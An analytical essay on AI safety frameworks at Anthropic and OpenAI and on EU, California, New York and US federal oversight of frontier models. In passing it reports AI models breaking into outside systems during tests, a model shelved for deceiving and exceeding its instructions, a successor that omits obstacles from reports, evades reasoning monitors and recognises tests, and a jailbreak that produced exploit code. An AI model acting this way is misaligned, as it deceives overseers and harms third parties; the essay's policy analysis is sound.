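Anthropic's own example shows how much it matters how the threshold is interpreted. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. AI tools that only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress would produce a 27-fold gain (3 × 9), equal to one and a half normal years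 of overall progress, and would not meet the threshold.

Version 3.4 redefined the threshold again on July 8. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI makes AI research ever faster, an idea that "has proven difficult to operationalize". Steady progress isn't a sign of that process, even if it depends on AI tools. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the normal rate of progress and AI tools restored it, the tools would have doubled progress compared with a world without them, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

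Each of these revisions has a sensible reason, and each rules out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. The July revision came a week before the cut-off date for the company's next assessment of its models. Whoever revised the definition presumably had access to the internal data it would soon apply to. METR, the outside evaluator, called it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by the cut-off date.

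### A narrower threshold for novel weapons

Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, changed the criterion for new types of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording concerned models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which records Anthropic's explanation of the change. A model now meets the criterion only if it can replace a kind of expert who is scarce worldwide, perhaps one of a few hundred people, so that a team with millions of dollars but no such specialist could take a weapon from design to use.

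A model that halves the work of a team that already employs one of these specialists might have met the old criterion but wouldn't meet the new one. Anthropic called the revision a clarification that matches the real danger more closely, and a shortage of expertise may indeed be the main obstacle to building such weapons.

Anthropic explained the change in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that model's safety results, so Opus 4.8 was probably under assessment when the wording changed. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in use by that spring, so it had a good idea of what its models could do in biology. Nothing published shows that either model would have failed under the old wording, but a company that redefines a threshold at such a moment can't easily prove that the results played no part. Anthropic could have reported both models' results against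 the old and new definitions.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the new scenario as a reasonable main concern but worries that Anthropic will now look at nothing else. He has also come to expect the company to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed when it is obviously dangerous but technically below. He thinks Anthropic's actual release decisions have been good so far. But he argues that a commitment only works if the company sometimes honors it when doing so seems pointless, and that changing a rule because of a pending event should be much harder than it is now.

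This fairly describes judgement replacing criteria. Judgement works as long as the people judging are careful and not under too much pressure, but written criteria are supposed to make those conditions unnecessary.

### Risk reports instead of fixed limits

Version 3.0 relies on risk reports for much of what thresholds used to do. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. For each danger, staff describe how harm could happen, what the models can do, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains. The company must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

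In the water-utility example, the old approach was like the 10% cut-off on the simulated network. A risk report is more like an essay on whether the model is safe enough to use, one that considers the network test, the safeguards and anything else that seems relevant. It can include evidence that nobody anticipated when setting a cut-off. Risk reports also cover models that only employees use, which release checkpoints miss. But nobody can say in advance what result would make Anthropic conclude that it should stop.

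The first reports have been frank but have contained mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic rated its overall risk "very low" in February and later corrected this to "low". The February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had separately found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. Mowshowitz was skeptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because the August one disclosed alarming facts that Anthropic could have withheld. He also complained that Anthropic conceded several of his objections and then left its conclusions unchanged.

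The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. In February it set out to build an internal system that could match the combined participants in its public reward program at finding jailbreaks. It declared the goal met in October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Choosing the comparison in advance was a form of prespecification, but Anthropic also judged the result. Williams and Freund sum up the whole arrangement by saying that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

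### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Trust demand an outside review of all or part of any risk report, requires the Trust's approval of the reviewers, and provides it with regular briefings. The approval requirement is useful because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. The policy also bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic.

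Unless the Trust requests an outside review, Anthropic has to arrange one only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one by August, although METR reviewed parts of that month's report under a separate arrangement.

If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. In all other cases, the chief executive and the scaling officer decide, and the Trust learns of the decision afterwards. The approval requirement covers the reasoning most open to abuse, but the company's executives write the report, so they largely decide how much it relies on the claim about rivals.

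The Trust's role in setting the criteria is only advisory. It resembles the FDA's advisory committee for aducanumab, except that the trustees also choose some of the directors who vote on changes. Those directors may listen to the trustees, but the policy's version history contains no public objection from the Trust to any change.

Employees provide another check, which version 3.4 reduced slightly. All regular staff used to receive the complete risk reports. Now at least 200 people do, and the rest get a version with a few cuts. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. It also agreed to disclose, at least in general terms, whenever it removes something from the public version.

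### The research threshold is met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in November 2026, in a filing to sell shares to the public, that it had met its research threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

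The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This provision is sensible because faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has happened. The decision is also the clearest case of Anthropic interpreting a criterion strictly rather than in its own favor. But outsiders can't check it. Zinner points out that the filing omits which future models are involved and how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and the company had withheld some of its forecasts from the public when METR studied its research.

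In February, Anthropic substantially changed what its policy requires if a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Under version 2.2, such a model would have needed, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Without it, Anthropic would have had to restrict the model and stop training others like it. Version 3.4 instead requires steps that don't include stopping training. Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical development work, test its models' goals systematically, and report on the results with outside review.

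Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it has partly paused anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the pause in an essay, the same month he proposed legislation to slow the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should. The company can likewise resume releases when its managers decide that the safeguards are good enough.

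## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: criteria that can depend on rivals

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay a model depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI had allowed for competitors' conduct in its own safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ten months earlier. The latest published version dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in November it was still using the levels defined there to classify new models. A separate framework from May 2026 covers legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

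### Who decides, and on what evidence

The framework covers three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines two capability thresholds. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too.

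These safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI doesn't state how high a probability of such harm it would accept. This is as if the board in the water-utility example had described the attack it feared but hadn't set the limit of one extra attack per decade.

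Staff begin with automated tests and decide in advance which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for deeper testing, including by outsiders, and it considers all the evidence rather than relying on a score alone. It then reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or improving the safeguards.

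The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same person appoints the group's members and its chair, and can act without waiting for their advice. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive makes the final decision on both the criteria and the results unless the board intervenes.

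AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version better organized than its predecessor. But it objects that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

### What High and Critical mean in practice

A model reaches the High level in AI research if it helps as much as "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. A model might write code faster than any such engineer and still fail to notice that an experiment makes no sense. Someone has to decide whether the speed makes up for such mistakes, and OpenAI can't observe how its researchers would have done with human assistants instead.

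In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to build working zero-day exploits of every severity, with no human help, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened".

OpenAI first applied this definition to its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes attacks that Astra built in tests run by experts. One broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Another combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones. Astra found two unknown flaws while taking that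 test.

OpenAI interpreted its definition of Critical strictly, although the label obliged it to add safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The 2025 version added a clause that applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared. OpenAI does not appear to have used it.

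The clause relies on marginal risk, measured against a baseline that includes the rival's model. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and a rival's new model can make strong safeguards look less worthwhile. The framework attaches none of the clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's release could influence a decision without any announcement. The capability thresholds are harder to loosen this way, because some of them compare OpenAI's model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which a rival's release doesn't change.

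Suppose three companies, A, B and C, have equally capable models, and a skilled attacker needs 100 hours to get past the safeguards on any of them. A and B have adopted OpenAI's clause, but C has not. C then releases a model whose safeguards take only 50 hours to get past.

| Step | A | B | C | Hours needed at the weakest company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C releases a weaker model | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
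| A adjusts | 60 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| B adjusts | 60 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| C cuts its safeguards again | 60 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| A and B adjust again | 35 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| C restores its original safeguards | 35 | 30 | 100 | 30 |

A and B follow the clause every time. They stay ahead of C, so their adjustments don't initially help an attacker who picks the easiest target. In the last row, C has repaired its safeguards, but the attacker now needs only 30 hours because A and B are still at the level they chose when C was worse. If they had stayed at 100, C's repair would have returned all three to their starting levels. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to restore safeguards once a rival improves. An expiry date on each adjustment would help, and so would a limit that also binds C. OpenAI has since called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

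The case for adjusting is strongest just after C's first release. From then on an attacker needs 50 hours whatever A does, so A's stricter safeguards don't stop that attacker. They can still get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can interrupt their work, including the work of people defending computer systems. If those customers move to C, more people end up using the less protected model, and A has less money for safety research. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

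This argument assumes that attackers can easily switch to C, which is less likely if C's model is weaker or harder to get. It also applies only to misuse by people. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. A rival's carelessness doesn't make that kind of accident less likely at OpenAI, and every additional poorly controlled model adds to the risk. The clause doesn't distinguish between the two dangers, and it would be easier to defend if it covered only safeguards against misuse.

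### Writing the Critical standard while Astra waited

For each kind of Critical ability, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had put off defining that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August 18, reports that the company had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

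Whether this counts as a halt depends on whether the rule applies to a model that only might be Critical, and on whether the new controls amounted to the missing standard. Either way, OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needs while a model that might be Critical was awaiting release. Prespecification is meant to prevent this, because a developer that already knows which safeguards it can deliver could set its requirements to match.

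The safeguards were substantial. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI didn't publish the results it would have considered too poor for release, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have passed.

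The slowdown is also evidence against the bleakest view of competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made slowing down unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public. Another incident at such a time could cost OpenAI more than the sales it might lose by pausing.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails and GPT-6.2 Astra passes

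OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it had shelved the new model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

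Neither is a High or Critical threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September 3 has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, so the general subject of these tests was already public. Around the same time, OpenAI had announced an evaluation of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that could block a model before employees used it. But the company does not appear to have published a passing score for either test.

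The closest written criterion, in the framework's appendix, is that a model shows "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". This is one of five possible arguments for safety, and the framework calls for "one or more" of them. OpenAI could perhaps have released GPT-6.1 Astra under the published text by arguing that its monitoring would catch any harmful actions. OpenAI seems to have applied a stricter standard than its written one.

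This is good evidence that a developer can stop its own release. OpenAI lost less by cancelling than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and OpenAI had launched two more GPT-6 models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Even so, OpenAI gave up what it had expected to be a major improvement.

The rule the company followed is harder to identify. If a model had to behave at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 should have failed too, because OpenAI reported that it went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI released it anyway. The company may have raised its standard after the Hugging Face incident, since it wrote in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior. If so, it changed the standard after seeing a bad result, but it made the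 standard more cautious and announced the change in general terms before deciding on GPT-6.1.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety report, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. It was also better at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, so the similar scores did not reassure him.

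GPT-6.2's reporting problem may have been much milder than GPT-6.1's. The report's highlights, though, compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the model OpenAI had rejected. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained what it changed between the two. Better training could explain the different decision, but so could a different test or a more lenient judgement.

OpenAI acknowledges that its written rules lag behind its practice. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper adds that OpenAI is still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

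### The staff who apply the criteria

Because the framework relies so much on judgement, it matters who does the judging. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the framework, the chief executive decides the resources for this work, so such a team isn't entitled to any set amount.

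In September OpenAI wrote that developing such capable models responsibly requires "a willingness to slow down" when protections are insufficient. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that statement, but outsiders still can't tell how strictly the company judged GPT-6.2, which it released two months later. OpenAI could help them by publishing both models' results on the two evaluations GPT-6.1 failed, along with the score it required.

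## Law in the European Union and California: developers write the criteria and the state checks them

When OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, no law required the company to follow it. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union expects much the same from developers that sign its Code of Practice. In both places the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

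### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, which the consultancy Emergo by UL quotes, includes serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must assess and reduce these risks, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk.

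The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work on the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe what a developer that signs the Code must do:

1. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one that its model has not reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justifies that method, and adds a safety margin for weak tests and failing safeguards.
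3. It continues developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria.
4. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report that defends the decision and states what would make that defense fail.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

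The developer in the water-utility example could use its existing criterion. Its 10% cut-off on the simulated network would mark a tier, and the halving from 20% would be the safety margin. But if its board had tolerated one extra successful attack a year, ten times its actual limit, successes could rise from 0.2 to 1.2 a year, and criminals' crossing rate could rise to 30% instead of 7.5%. The developer could complete the same four steps with these numbers. The Code requires "appropriate" tiers but contains no figure that would rule these out, so the AI Office would have to argue that one extra successful attack a year was too many.

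The Code does limit what a developer can leave out. Every signatory must define tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A framework that omitted cyberattacks, as Anthropic's policy now does, therefore wouldn't meet the Code. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office a reason to object if one developer promises much less than its peers.

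CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that because developers define the criteria in advance, they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is only partly true under the Code. A developer must settle its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and by then it may have most of the test results. It can also revise the framework later, if it logs the change, gives a reason and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The rules on updates don't say how long before a release a change must be made. The AI Office can therefore see a developer's criteria drift over time, but the Code doesn't forbid it. The public may see less, because developers publish only summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

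### What the Commission can do about weak criteria

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

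These are strong powers, but the burden of proof differs from that in drug approval. A drug company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell a drug, whereas an AI developer has to send a report and can then release the model without waiting for permission. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In the water example, 8 successes in 100 runs would not be enough evidence for a regulator that had to show the true rate was above 10%.

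The Commission does not appear to have rejected any developer's criteria so far. Its first inquiries concern accidents. In October it asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic for information about a case in which Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

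The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute this reading of the Act. If the lawyers are right, only the Code's voluntary commitments might cover a developer's decisions before training and before internal use.

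### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and set up a working group to propose an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In September 2025 Newsom signed the resulting law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In its analysis, a California Assembly committee described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

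Most of the duties in California's law fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it involves outside assessors. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A single document can meet both California's and the EU's requirements, and METR (2025) has drafted a template for one.

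The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

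This definition sets how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely a developer may let it be. One developer could accept a 1% chance a year and another one in a million, and neither has to state a number. The definition also leaves out some serious dangers. In the water example, criminals run the attacks with the model's help, so the developer could probably omit that danger from its framework even if an attack injured hundreds of people.

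The law is stricter than the companies' own policies in one respect. It lets a developer disregard dangerous information from its model that people could easily find elsewhere, but not if the other source is also an AI model. This prevents one form of "risk creep", in which each company counts its rivals' models as part of the existing danger.

The law does little to stop developers from loosening their criteria. Suppose the water developer's model succeeds in 12 runs out of 100, above the cut-off of 10. On Monday the company raises the cut-off to 15, and on Tuesday it releases the model. California requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. If it does that and makes no misleading statements, it has complied with the law, because its framework allowed the release by Tuesday.

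The state also has few ways to verify what developers report. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. But the law doesn't authorize any agency to test a model or block a release. An earlier draft required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

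### New York removes its ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature first passed a law that set the standard for releasing a model, rather than letting developers write their own. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek a court order as well as a penalty. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

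Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed it in December 2025 after they agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original article with duties close to California's, including thresholds that the developer defines. BillTrack50 lists the new penalties.

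| Law | What a release must satisfy | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code | The developer's own criteria, which the Commission can challenge | 3% of yearly sales | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced |
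| New York RAISE Act, amended | The developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum is $300 million.

Hochul had a point about specificity, since "unreasonable" is as open to interpretation as the "reasonably likely" standard under which the FDA approved aducanumab. A developer could have learned what the word meant only when a court ruled on its model, and judges might have found a risk unreasonable mainly because the harm had since happened. But the amendment removed the standard instead of making it more specific, and left developers to describe their own, which are often just as vague. Lawmakers could have kept the ban and had an agency publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable risks.

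Under the original text, the attorney general could still have argued that releasing the model created an unreasonable risk, because raising the cut-off from 10 to 15 on Monday would not have made the model any safer.

New York's final law is somewhat tougher than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, describe their practices "in detail", and get the state's agreement if they want to report on internal use less often than every three months. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. It is unclear whether that office could set a minimum threshold, because the statute leaves thresholds to the developer.

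### How good the self-written criteria are

These laws had to build on company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded those frameworks using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The percentages depend on SaferAI's own idea of good risk management, and its graders scored whether a commitment was present, not how well it would work. Comparing the companies with each other is less open to that objection. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which scored 54%. So a typical company could triple its score by copying commitments its competitors had already made. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined framework scored 75% and the median company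 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Even the combined framework scored only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk, which includes deciding how much risk to tolerate. Companies can't fix this weakness by copying each other. The study came out in December 2025, before California's law took effect, so it can't show whether legal duties have improved the frameworks.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, is the first detailed look at putting SB 53 into practice. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but waiting leaves people unprotected. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose information that can inform later rules. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

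The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and has to make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The statute is weak on reporting because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify. The report also recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and the quality of the criteria depends heavily on that choice.

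One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives developers' reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't discredit its analysis, but they suggest that the state and the companies it checks are hiring from the same small pool of experts.

### The incentive to promise less

The main argument for this arrangement is that it uses developers' knowledge of their models while the state keeps the power to object. That knowledge is a good reason to let developers design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them choose how much risk to tolerate. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, examined nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they stay within that limit. US nuclear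 operators, for example, must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year.

British nuclear regulation relies less on fixed numbers and is closer to the EU's approach. Each operator writes its own safety case, but it must show that any further reduction in risk would cost disproportionately more than it was worth. The operator can't change that test. It also needs a license before it can run a plant, so the regulator can object before operation begins. The EU could use a similar test to judge whether a developer's criteria are "appropriate", without setting a numerical limit for every danger.

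The main objection is that holding developers to their own promises rewards them for promising less. Under SB 53, a delay like Anthropic's three-day overrun on a round of tests could count as a violation, while a rival that had promised to test "as appropriate" could wait a year without breaking any promise. Companies would have a reason to avoid setting deadlines, since the one with the better policy would face a greater risk of legal action by the attorney general.

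*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this complaint more broadly. It argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has already "walked back or worked around" its commitments.

There is little evidence that legal duties caused any of this. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so companies clearly had other reasons to promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but it did not cite legal liability as a reason. A fine of $1 million is also too small to matter much to a company with over $500 million in revenue. A public lawsuit could cost the company more, especially when it is trying to sell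 shares.

A developer may be able to limit a promise without deleting it by keeping it out of the framework that the law covers. OpenAI has a separate framework for its legal obligations. If only that one counts as the company's framework under SB 53, OpenAI could depart from the *Preparedness Framework* without breaking the law's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. Regulators could deal with this by treating every published safety commitment as part of the framework, but companies might then publish fewer commitments.

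The Code's "state-of-the-art" requirement is the best protection in either law against developers promising less. If the AI Office interpreted it as the best commitment any developer has made on each point, most companies would have to improve a great deal, as the gap between 18% and 54% suggests. But this standard could fall if the leading companies weakened their commitments. Anthropic, which had the highest score in the study, withdrew one of the most demanding promises in its policy two months later.

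## The US government's release decisions of 2026: a regulator without published criteria

Like California and New York, the federal government has passed no law specifying how much risk an AI model may pose. But in June 2026 it forced one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a launch. It has not published the standard it used in either case.

### An order that selects models for review

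In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and officials began looking for a way to examine such models before release. On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects those of the US government, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

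A developer can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order therefore sets a threshold for which models enter the review but doesn't say what counts as passing. In the water-utility example, this would be like requiring an inspection of any model that can attempt the crossing, without deciding how many successful crossings are too many. The order also rules out using its review provisions to create mandatory licensing. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House wrote that day in a post quoted by PBS.

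### Anthropic's two models disappear for 19 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

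Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the department's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

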